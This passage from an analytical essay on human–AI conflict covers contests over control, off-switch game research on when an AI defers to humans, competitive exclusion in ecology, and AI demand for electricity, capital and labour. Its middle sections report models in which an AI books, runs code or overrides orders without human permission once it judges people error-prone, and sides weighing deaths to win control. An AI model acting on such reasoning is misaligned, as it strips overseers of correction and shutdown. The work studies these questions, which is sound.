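Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* replies that this class of models rests on unwarranted assumptions, and argues that optimism can lead to war through a risky low offer or through costly attempts to show strength. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) then examines models in which either side can start a war alone. In these models, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The papers disagree about how much optimism explains, but in both accounts something has to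 connect the beliefs to the fighting.

### Fighting over who decides

If humans and an AI expect to disagree repeatedly, they may stop arguing about each plan and start competing for the right to choose. That right is a rival good, since two parties with opposite plans cannot both have the final say. Neither side has to want power for its own sake, because an agent can adopt a self-referring goal ("that I decide") purely as a means to an impersonal one.

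The stakes are also much higher when one fight settles many disputes. Suppose the winner of the first fight makes a hundred decisions like the one about the supplies. Humans estimate that their control would save 4,000 lives, and the AI estimates that its control would save 7,000. At the same odds, humans would accept a fight that killed up to 2,400 people rather than give up control permanently, and the AI would accept one that killed up to 2,800.

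The political scientist Stephen Walt describes this danger among states in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argues that states form alliances mainly against threats and that a shared ideology matters less than people suppose. Some ideologies even divide their followers. When a doctrine requires all believers to form one movement under one leader, every government except the leader's must accept orders from abroad. A dispute about doctrine then becomes a challenge to the leader's authority. Monarchies can support each other more easily because no king has to obey another to be legitimate.

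Walt's examples include international communism. The Soviet Union and China both wanted communism to spread worldwide, and each claimed to know what the doctrine required. After Stalin's death, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced him and sought peaceful coexistence with the West, which Mao Zedong regarded as a retreat from revolution. According to *The Sino-Soviet Split*, the alliance had broken up by 1962. The Soviet bloc had already expelled Yugoslavia in 1948 and quarrelled with Albania in 1961, but a break with China was much more serious because the Soviet-led world depended on ideological unity. In 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

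In *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), the historian Lorenz Lüthi attributes the split mostly to genuine disagreement about the past, present and future of communism. Other explanations emphasise the long border between two powerful states, or American efforts to drive them apart. Lüthi's explanation fits the supplies example well, because both sides shared an aim but disagreed about how to achieve it. But Mao also had a personal interest in leading the movement, and the two governments wanted security and territory for their own countries, so their goals were never purely impersonal.

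Walt's argument also suggests that the two sides could avoid such contests by doing without a single leader where the work allows it. Suppose humans and the AI disagree about the supplies and a quarantine. Humans think their quarantine plan would save 50 more lives than the AI's, while the AI thinks its plan would save 10 more than theirs. If humans decide on the quarantine and the AI decides on the supplies, humans gain 50 lives by their own estimate and the AI gains 70 by its own, compared with letting the other side decide both. Tossing a coin over each question would give them an average of 45 and 40, respectively. Dividing authority can therefore be better for both sides than having equal chances of deciding everything, though it works only if each side respects the other's decision.

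### When an AI would let humans decide

Conflict over control would not arise if the AI willingly left the final decision to humans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI that wants only what is best for a human would do so. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, and only the human knows *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch. Being switched off is worth 0 to both.

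An example from Stuart Russell shows why it can be best for an AI to ask before acting. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will say yes with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

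Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, meaning she allows exactly the actions that are good for her, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But a robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the human's choice. It has a reason to wait only if it believes that the human will choose correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child a big red off switch.

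Between these extremes, the robot has to balance its own uncertainty against human error. When its belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is:

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *P*

Here *r* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and *P* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is the better choice when the robot is very unsure and the human responds strongly to what is actually good for her, but not when the robot is confident and expects her to overrule it often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

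This result counts against the hope that shared goals will keep humans in charge. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, but it loses that reason if it knows that it shares their goal exactly. Its main remaining reason to ask is that humans may know facts that it doesn't, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. An AI that was sure about both the goal and the facts would see a human veto as a mistake.

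A designer could make the AI more willing to wait by making it less certain, but the AI could become less useful. This happened in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues when robots were more uncertain than the evidence justified. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robots had more actions to choose from.

### If the AI thinks humans are wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One kind of robot obeys every order, while another uses the orders to estimate what she wants and does whatever seems best for her. If its model of the human is correct, the second robot does better on average whenever she is not perfectly rational. It also obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen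 anyway.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, such robots disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary, but they still did better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should obey for a trial period, such as ten orders, while it checks its model. One common method of estimating preferences should nearly always lead a robot to follow the first order it receives. If the method would often have led the robot to refuse, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the long term they favour robots that judge for themselves when to obey, but for now they want designers to "err on the side of obedience".

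*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little human error can remove the incentive to wait. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob does better to book without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. Alice could easily be wrong that often because she misunderstands the question or deceives herself about what she wants.

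The same calculation applies to the supplies. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that plan B would save 70 more lives than plan A, and thinks that otherwise A would save 40 more. Choosing B at once would save an average of 59 more lives than choosing A. If humans pick the worse plan with probability *e*, letting them decide would save an average of 63 − 67*e* more lives than choosing A. The AI would defer only if it expected them to be wrong less than about 6% of the time.

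Rob might still listen to Alice because her answer is evidence, but then ignore it. Neth stresses that learning from people is different from letting them decide. He adds that some agents might not even want to listen. For example, an agent that gives special weight to the worst possible outcome may avoid free information because it could be misleading.

Even perfect human judgment is not enough if each side has private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same payoff.

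| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Suppose the AI always asks permission but cannot explain what it has seen. The human should then refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and requests permission only for new code, the average rises to 1.75. The human is better off on average under this policy, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI bypasses her in half of all cases.

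If the AI could tell the human everything it had seen, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited number of messages, can lead the AI to defer less often under the best policy. Both changes leave the average payoff the same or higher, so an AI and a human who cared only about results would have no reason to object.

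## What ecology says about populations that need the same resources

Even if humans and an AI agreed about every plan and never fought, one could still harm the other by using up what it needed. Ecologists have studied this kind of harm for about a century, mostly in organisms that don't make plans. Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource cannot live together indefinitely at steady numbers. If one has even a slight advantage, it eventually displaces the other.

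### Gause's experiments

Ecologists often name the principle after the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, although he never stated it in this form. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause describes growing two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, in small tubes. Every day he replaced the liquid and added the same amount of bacteria to keep the food supply constant. He also removed a tenth of each population to count it and did not put it back.

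When each species lived alone on the same food, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* must have used about 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia* (105/64). In tubes that held both, the two species grew for five days and reached about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. That is equivalent to 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, so by then they were eating all the food.

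After the fifth day, one species could increase only if the other declined. Sampling for the daily count removed a tenth of each population, and *P. aurelia* grew back faster, taking some of the food that had supported *P. caudatum*. This happened every day until no *P. caudatum* remained.

Neither species attacked the other. They competed but were never in conflict, as defined above, because neither put any effort into taking food from the other or keeping the other from getting it.

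*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* explains that *P. bursaria* lived mostly on yeast, while the other two lived mostly on bacteria floating in the liquid. Someone who knew only that all three species needed food could not have predicted which pairs could live together.

Either *P. caudatum* or *P. aurelia* could win, depending on whether multiplying quickly or tolerating waste mattered more. The bacteria that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better.

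### The competition equations

Gause tested a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed in the 1920s. A population's carrying capacity, *K*, is the size at which it stops growing when it lives alone. When two populations share resources, each also takes up some of the other's room. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the room that one member of population 2 takes from population 1, compared with the room that one of population 1's own members takes. If the populations have sizes *N*₁ and *N*₂ and maximum growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, they grow or shrink at these rates:

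- d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + α₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)
- d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + α₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

To find out whether population 1 can survive, suppose that only a few of its members are left and population 2 has reached its carrying capacity. Population 2 then takes up α₁₂*K*₂ of population 1's room, and population 1 can recover only if that leaves some over. Both populations persist if each could recover in this way:

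*K*₁ > α₁₂*K*₂ and *K*₂ > α₂₁*K*₁

Suppose the carrying capacities are 100 and 150 and both competition coefficients are 0.5. At its carrying capacity, population 2 takes up 75 of population 1's 100 units of room. Population 1 at its own capacity takes up 50 of population 2's 150, so both survive. Their sizes settle at about 33 and 133, where *N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 100 and *N*₂ + 0.5*N*₁ = 150. If both coefficients are 0.9, population 2 at its capacity takes up 135 units, more than population 1's 100, so population 1 dies out.

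| Both competition coefficients | Final sizes with capacities of 100 and 150 | Final sizes with capacities of 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 150 | 100 and 100 |
| 0.5 | 33 and 133 | 67 and 67 |
| 0.65 | 4 and 147 | 61 and 61 |
| 0.9 | 0 and 150 | 53 and 53 |

Coexistence in this sense can be very bad for the weaker population. At 0.65, population 1 survives at 4% of the size it would have alone.

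If the two species in Gause's tubes competed only for food, each unit of *P. caudatum* took the place of 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and each unit of *P. aurelia* took the place of 0.61 units of *P. caudatum*. A full population of 105 units of *P. aurelia* would then have taken the place of 0.61 × 105 = 64 units of *P. caudatum*, exactly as many as a tube could support, so neither species could have displaced the other. The daily removals gave *P. aurelia* a slight advantage. If they are treated as a constant loss of a tenth a day, Gause's growth rates of 1.12 for *P. aurelia* and 0.79 for *P. caudatum* imply that a tube could support about 96 units of *P. aurelia* or 56 of *P. caudatum*. The 96 units of *P. aurelia* would take the place of 58 units of *P. caudatum*, slightly more than the tube could support.

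In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) fitted the equations to Gause's data with modern software and found a close match for the two competing species. The equations fit less closely for another classic experiment, in which predatory mites hunted plant-eating mites across a grid of oranges and both populations rose and fell irregularly.

### Overlap and competitive ability

The ecologist Peter Chesson showed that the outcome depends on two quantities, which Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine (2022), in *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory*, derive from the Lotka-Volterra model. In the notation used here, they are:

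- niche overlap: ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁)
- relative competitive ability: κ₁/κ₂ = (*K*₁/*K*₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂)

The populations coexist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

With capacities of 100 and 150 and equal coefficients, relative ability is 100/150, or about 0.67, which is above an overlap of 0.5 but below an overlap of 0.9. If the two populations competed equally well, the ratio would be 1 and they could coexist at any overlap below 1.

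The more unequal the competitors, the less overlap the weaker one can survive. If population 2 could grow to 1,000 instead of 150, population 1 would need an overlap below 0.1 to survive, and even at 0.05 it would fall from 100 to about 50. This closely parallels Mohseni's warning that humans lose protection as AI becomes more capable, but in the ecological model the danger comes from growth alone, without threats or bargaining.

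Chesson's condition gives the final outcome but not how long it takes. Suppose population 1 can grow by at most 10% a year. If its capacity is 100, the other population's is 150, and their overlap is 0.9, population 1 ends up shrinking by about 3.5% a year and halves every 20 years. If the overlap is complete but the capacities are 100 and 101, it never shrinks by more than 0.1% a year, so halving takes at least about 700 years. Technion's *Theoretical community ecology* says that both very similar and very dissimilar species may therefore live together for long periods, and that similar competitive strength often helps them do so more than different resource use does. Carmel et al. (2017) also look to the nature of exclusion for the most basic explanation of coexistence.

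*Niche Overlap Is Not Enough*, by Goldberg, Shtossel and colleagues, describes a model in which communities with identical overlap could fluctuate in opposite ways, because overlap does not measure how much of a resource each species uses up relative to what it gains from it.

### Evidence from plants and microbes

If the theory is right, coexisting species should usually limit their own members more than they limit each other. In *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (2018), Adler, Smull and colleagues screened more than 5,400 publications and found only 39 studies that had properly measured both kinds of competition. In about two-thirds of the species pairs, plants suffered from neighbours of both species, and competition was four to five times stronger within a species than between species. The average niche overlap was 0.21. In most of the other pairs, plants suffered from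 neighbours of their own species but benefited from neighbours of the other.

These figures come largely from plants that were already living together. Pairs with too much overlap may have stopped living together before anyone measured them, and Adler and colleagues did find more overlap in experiments than in observations of undisturbed vegetation. Tuck et al. (2018) suggest that competition also pushes each species into the spots where it competes best. A researcher who measures the plants there will find little competition between species, although each would spread if the other were gone. Low overlap can therefore result from past competition, so it does not show that two species new to the same place would coexist.

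A newer analysis conflicts with the main finding. *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance* (Shinohara and Ohsaki, 2025) compiles 89 observations from 12 sets of experiments in which researchers planted species either in clumps of their own kind or randomly mixed with others. If plants compete hardest with their own kind, they should do worse in clumps. On average there was no clear difference, and in 53 of the 89 observations the plants did better in clumps. Short plants did especially well in clumps, probably because they were kept out of the shade of taller species.

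Shinohara and Ohsaki think Adler and colleagues may have overstated their result by giving precise and imprecise measurements the same weight. The two analyses also measured different things. Adler and colleagues estimated the effect of each additional neighbour, while a plant's performance in a clump depends on both its neighbours' size and how much their needs overlap with its own.

*Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups* (Buche, Spaak and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison, covering 953 pairs of species that include bacteria, yeast, plankton and land plants. It measures niche differences on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means that the species do not affect each other. The median was 0.86 for species in pairs that the models predicted would coexist and 0.02 for species in the other pairs. Differences in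 competitive ability were similar in both groups, at 0.36 and 0.41.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Technion group's emphasis on competitive strength, because that group asks how long species last together, while Buche and colleagues ask whether they can do so permanently. Buche and colleagues also warn that their data come mostly from species that live in the same places, and that competitive ability mattered more in studies of species with no shared history. Humans and AI systems have hardly any shared history, so they are closer to the species in those studies.

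### Do close relatives compete harder?

Charles Darwin expected the fiercest competition between close relatives, because they tend to have similar habits and needs. The idea resembles Spolaore and Wacziarg's explanation of why states with common ancestors fight more often.

Shinohara and Ohsaki found no clear effect of relatedness among the plants they examined. But very few of the pairs were close relatives, and many experiments grew a plant with several competitors at once, so the researchers had to average how distantly related the competitors were to it. Earlier tests had mixed results. Some found that distant relatives had more distinct niches, while an experiment with freshwater green algae found no effect of relatedness on how species coexist.

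One possible reason is that the traits that determine which resources a plant uses, such as root depth, can evolve quickly. How closely two plants are related may therefore be a poor guide to whether they use the same resources. For humans and AI, too, it may be safer to look at what each uses than at how similar they are.

### Relatives who compete with each other

Within a species, relatives are the closest thing in biology to agents with shared interests. They carry many of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carrier help a relative who has a copy of it. The biologist William Hamilton expressed this in the 1960s as a rule. Natural selection favours helping when

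*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings in most animals). Relatedness has the same role in this rule as the concern weight *w*, since it sets how much another's gain counts against one's own loss.

Hamilton thought that animals that stay near their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbours, because the neighbours would mostly be kin. But such neighbours also compete for the same food and nesting places. In 1992, the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that these two effects cancel exactly in a simple model, because each extra offspring that one animal raises takes a place from a neighbour's offspring.

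A version of Hamilton's rule includes this effect. Let *B* be what the relative would gain if neighbours did not compete, and let *a* be how local the competition is, from 0 (spread over the whole population) to 1 (entirely among neighbours). Then:

*b* = *B* − *a* × (*B* − *c*)

Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that its sibling has three more. When *a* is 0, *b* is 3 and selection favours helping, since half of 3 is more than 1. When *a* is 0.5, *b* falls to 2, and selection neither favours nor opposes helping, since half of 2 is exactly 1. When *a* is 1, *b* equals *c*, so helping only moves an offspring from one family member to another, and selection would favour it only if *r* were greater than 1.

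For the same reason, a side with a concern weight of 0.5 still wanted all 10 units in the earlier energy example. A side with partial concern gives only when the gift is worth more to the receiver than to itself. This happens, for example, when help lets a family grow into space that strangers would otherwise fill.

### Brothers in a fig

In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin use fig wasps as an extreme example of this effect. The wasps develop inside figs, and in many species the males have no wings. They mate with the females in their own fig before the females fly away, so all the competition among males is local. Males of some species do not fight, but in others they have armoured bodies and huge jaws, and they cut off each other's limbs and heads.

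Hamilton had expected less fighting in species whose competing males were more closely related. In 2001, West's team tested this with 25 wasp species from Malaysian figs. They collected figs just before the wasps emerged and scored each male's injuries from 0 to 8, with half a point for a lost antenna. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males, because broods contain a larger share of females when fewer mothers lay eggs in a fig. They also accounted for the tendency of related species to fight about equally often.

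Males were no less injured in species where they were more closely related. They fought more where females were scarce. The number of females explained about 28% of the variation in injuries, while relatedness explained about 6%, which could easily have been chance. The average number of females in a fig ranged from fewer than two to more than 500 across the species.

A likely reason is that a fight does not reduce the number of females. If one male kills another, the survivors mate with the females the victim would have mated with. When the survivors are as closely related to the killer as the victim was, the family loses no offspring. Likewise, in the earlier calculation, a side with any concern weight below 1 seizes the whole stock if doing so destroys none of it. Moderate concern would do more to prevent a fight over a power station, because that fight can cut the supply of electricity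 that both sides need.

The 25 species provided only 16 independent comparisons, and West's team estimated relatedness without genetic tests. Cook, Reuter and colleagues point out in *Fighting in fig wasps* that males might avoid killing brothers because brothers seldom share a fig, or might kill brothers because they cannot recognise them. Still, in pollinating fig wasps, whose males often share a fig with their brothers, fighting between brothers evolved at least four separate times.

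### Day-care centres in Toronto

Organisations are in some ways a better comparison for humans and AI, because they have stated purposes and can make agreements. In *Organizational Niches and the Dynamics of Organizational Founding* (1994), Joel Baum and Jitendra Singh measured niche overlap between day-care centres in Toronto by the ages of the children each centre was licensed to take. For example, if one centre takes children aged two to four and another takes children aged four and five, they overlap at age four, which is one of the first centre's three ages and one of the second's two.

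In a companion study of closures, Baum and Singh found that centres were more likely to close when they overlapped more with others in the ages they served. Centres that served different ages made closure less likely, perhaps because a centre for toddlers can pass children on to one for older children. All the centres had much the same purpose, which was to look after children, but the threat to a centre came from others that needed the same families.

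Organizations, unlike *Paramecium*, can also draw on outside support. Between 1971 and 1987, Toronto centres with ties to established institutions, such as government agencies, were more likely to survive, and their advantage grew as competition intensified.

These data cannot show that overlap caused the closures. The number of centres for a given age also depends on how many parents want places, and a neighbourhood that attracts many centres may differ from others in ways that affect how long centres last.

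### From populations to people and AI

The ecological models do not include values. An AI that shared every human value would use as much of each resource as one that shared none, if both ran on the same machines in the same numbers. What an AI wants matters in these models only because it affects what the AI uses and how far it expands. How much human and AI needs overlap is a separate question about particular resources, such as electricity and land.

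Exclusion also does not require hostility, so the absence of a fight does not show that both sides are safe. If AI companies outbid households for electricity, the households lose it through ordinary purchases. This is not a failure in bargaining theory, which addresses why two sides would fight when they could have made a deal.

The analogy is weakest where it treats growth as automatic. Populations in the Lotka-Volterra model expand whenever they have room, but an AI system expands only if it, or someone who controls it, wants more machines and can get them. People and AI can also build power stations to increase the supply of electricity, while *Paramecium* cannot increase its own food supply. In the model, though, extra supply does not prevent exclusion. If both carrying capacities double to 200 and 300, their ratio is still 0.67, and an overlap of 0.9 still eliminates the first population.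 New power stations would help only if the AI did not grow until it used the extra electricity too.

The two sides could agree on a limit instead. With capacities of 100 and 150 and both competition coefficients at 0.9, population 1 would settle at 55 if population 2 stopped at 50. But the limit would have to hold for as long as population 2 could grow past it, which raises the commitment problem again.

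Species can evolve to use different resources. Yamamichi and colleagues describe how rapid evolution can allow competitors to coexist, although it can also help an established species keep a newcomer out. AI developers could switch resources much faster, for example by moving data centres to land that nobody wants to live on or farm.

Suppose such changes cut population 2's effect on population 1 from 0.9 to 0.5, while population 1's effect on population 2 stayed at 0.9. Population 1 would then survive at about 45, and population 2 would settle at about 109. If population 2 had stopped at 109 but kept using the same resources as before, population 1 would have settled at only about 2.

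Population 2 would still lose 41 of the 150 it could have had by excluding population 1. If a unit of each population counts equally, an AI in its position would accept that loss only if its concern weight for humans were above 0.9. But humans would gain 45, more than the AI lost, so they could compensate it for making the change and still benefit. They would have to do so early, because they would have little to offer once their population had almost disappeared.

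## Which resources humans and AI both need

In the ecological models, a weaker population can survive beside a stronger one only if their needs overlap little enough. Human and AI needs overlap much more for some resources than for others. For example, data centres don't need bread, but they do need electricity and can outbid a bakery for it.

Today's demand reflects the aims of companies and their customers, not the AI's own goals. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals", and companies build data centres because people pay for what the machines do. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), major providers of AI models reported that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had grown fivefold. So a town that loses a grid connection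 to a data centre has lost it to other people. Today's demand is still relevant because an AI with its own goals would probably run on the same kind of machines.

### Electricity, water and land

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and sites built mainly for AI used 50% more. Total world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the agency's November projection of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Earlier in the year, the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of world demand.

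Three percent is a small share, but data centres cluster in a few places. One 100-megawatt site can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. However, the IEA expects some proposed projects to fail.

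People will also need more energy, largely to keep cool. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports the IEA's estimate that cooling will account for more than 40% of the growth in global energy demand to 2035 (*IEA拉响能源“需求警报”*, 2026). In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households endure high temperatures and fewer than 20% have air conditioning. Data centres need cooling too, so people and AI may both need the most power on the same hot afternoons.

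Households do not always pay more for electricity when a data centre opens. The IEA says new demand can raise prices where supply is tight, because somebody has to pay for new power stations and lines. Where there is spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower the average price by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

The overlap in water is smaller. People drink water, wash in it and grow food with it, while an AI needs it only to carry heat away from its machines or from the power stations that supply them. A single rack of advanced servers gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, but operators can often save water by cooling with air or recirculating the same liquid, which usually takes more electricity.

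AI servers take up little land. By 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The solar farms and power lines that supply it need far more room, and some of that land could have held homes or crops. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that competition for housing land could leave workers worse off even if their wages stayed the same. The rich would take the best places near city centres, and workers would live further out and commute for longer.

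### Chips, capital and paid work

Humans and AI both need chip-making capacity. Few people have a direct use for AI chips, but phones, cars and hospital scanners also need chips, and manufacturers can move some of their factories and engineers between products. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

Manufacturers can eventually make more chips. In slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek separates reproducible resources, such as computing hardware and robots, from irreproducible ones, such as land, energy and raw materials. The chip shortage may even protect households for now by limiting how much electricity AI can use. The IEA says such bottlenecks make very rapid growth in data centre demand less likely in the near term, but that demand after 2030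 could be higher than it projects if investment removes the bottlenecks.

Humans and AI need almost entirely the same capital, since the same savings can pay for a data centre, a hospital or a block of flats. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected the figure to rise by 75% in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. The five companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production. Data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund themselves, so the companies increasingly compete with other borrowers.

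Paid work is also rival, because only one worker can fill a given job. But a person needs the wage to live, while an AI system doesn't unless it has to pay for its own electricity. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of Korinek's talks, recounts that land was the bottleneck for most of history and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution reversed that, and AI may reverse it again if companies can manufacture labour. Losing paid work is especially serious because people use their wages to buy all the other resources.

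### Similar goals and similar needs are separate

Two AIs running on the same machines draw the same power and need no food, even if one has human values and the other has alien goals.

Some people with very strange goals still have ordinary needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention a philosophers' example of someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. He still needs food and shelter. A computer model of an ordinary person's mind would want much the same things as its neighbours but would run on electricity rather than food.

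Goals do affect how much an agent wants beyond its upkeep, but their similarity to human goals is a poor guide to that amount. Another of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a digital mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. This goal is very unlike a human one, but the universe already satisfies it. An AI with an ordinary human wish for a bigger house and many descendants could use far more resources.

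### How people could lose resources without a fight

Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy, people together need 10 units to survive, and each buyer gets energy in proportion to income. If people earn half of all income, they get 50 units. If their share of income falls to 5%, they get only 5 units, and some of them cannot survive, even if nobody attacks them or breaks a promise.

This can happen even if people's incomes do not fall. Suppose people and AI systems each earn $100 and spend half of it on a fixed supply of energy, at $1 a unit. If the AI systems' income rises to $1,900 and people's stays the same, total spending on energy rises to $1,000 and the price to $10, so the $50 that people spend buys 5 units instead of 50. Even if they spent their entire income on energy, they would get only about 9.5 units and have nothing left for food.

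Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, builds a general model of this process that treats humans and AI agents identically. Both work, absorb resources, and grow in number when they absorb more than they need to maintain themselves. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he says that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but he thinks the two have the same economic function.

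In a simple version of the model, a fixed stock of land and energy, *T*, combines with labour to produce a single good. If the stock and labour matter equally, output is

*Y* = √(*T* × (*A*ₕ*N*ₕ + *A*ₘ*N*ₘ))

where *N*ₕ and *N*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are the amounts of work each can do. Workers earn what one more of them would add to output. Wages come to half of output in total, and the other half goes as rent to whoever owns the land and energy.

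Let *T* be 100, and suppose a person needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, the economy can support 100 people. Now add machines that each do as much work as a person for a quarter of the upkeep. The table shows the sizes at which the human and machine populations stabilize, depending on how much of the land and energy humans own.

| Share of land and energy that humans own | Humans | Machines |
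|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 267 |
| 50% | 93 | 872 |
| 5% | 11 | 1,521 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,600 |

The technology is the same in every row. When humans own everything, the machines raise output so much that the economy can support a third more people than before. Each person then earns only a quarter of a unit by working and lives mainly on rent. Without the rent, nobody could survive on that wage. (If a machine needed more than half as much upkeep as a person, humans would be most numerous with no machines at all.)

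Korinek then lets machines become more and more productive. He finds that human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- humans keep all the rents, and AI agents get only their upkeep
- AI agents have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume
- AI agents cannot do without some good that only human labour can help produce

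The second condition is about how much human and AI needs overlap, and none of the three conditions requires shared values. But the model also assumes that AI agents spend their income on maintaining and multiplying themselves, which in effect sets their concern weight for humans to 0. An AI that cared enough about people could give them energy they could no longer afford.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect the danger to be easy to miss at first, because early AI agents would mostly need things that people don't, such as silicon, and humanity would gain from trading with them. Land and energy prices would rise sharply only once there were many agents. Even then, the population could shrink without anyone starving, if enough couples decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

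### Minds that can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considers AI that starts with human values. He imagines that engineers learn to copy a person's brain into a computer, cell by cell, before they know how to design an intelligent machine. The resulting software, which he calls an upload and others call an emulation, would think and behave like the original person and would be easy to copy.

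One of his uploads is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy already knows contract law, so it can start work at once. If lawyers earn $100 a day and an upload can live decently on $10, it makes sense to keep making copies until the wage falls close to $10. Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones would be enough to fill the profession. A human lawyer who needs $50 a day to live could then no longer support herself by practicing law, even though the uploads that replaced her share her tastes and morals.

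Hanson doesn't expect those values to stay the same. Uploads that accept low wages and don't mind hard lives would leave the most copies, and lenders would look for such people to copy from the start. Over many rounds of copying, he expects selection to favour whatever brings a family of copies the highest financial return in the long run. Even attitudes to death might change, so that an upload regards the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

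The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), criticises Hanson for inferring how emulations would behave from how people usually behave. Caplan asks why investors who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group wouldn't pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such emulations would be poor examples of AI with typical human values. This would not help human lawyers, because a workaholic emulation would accept even less pay.

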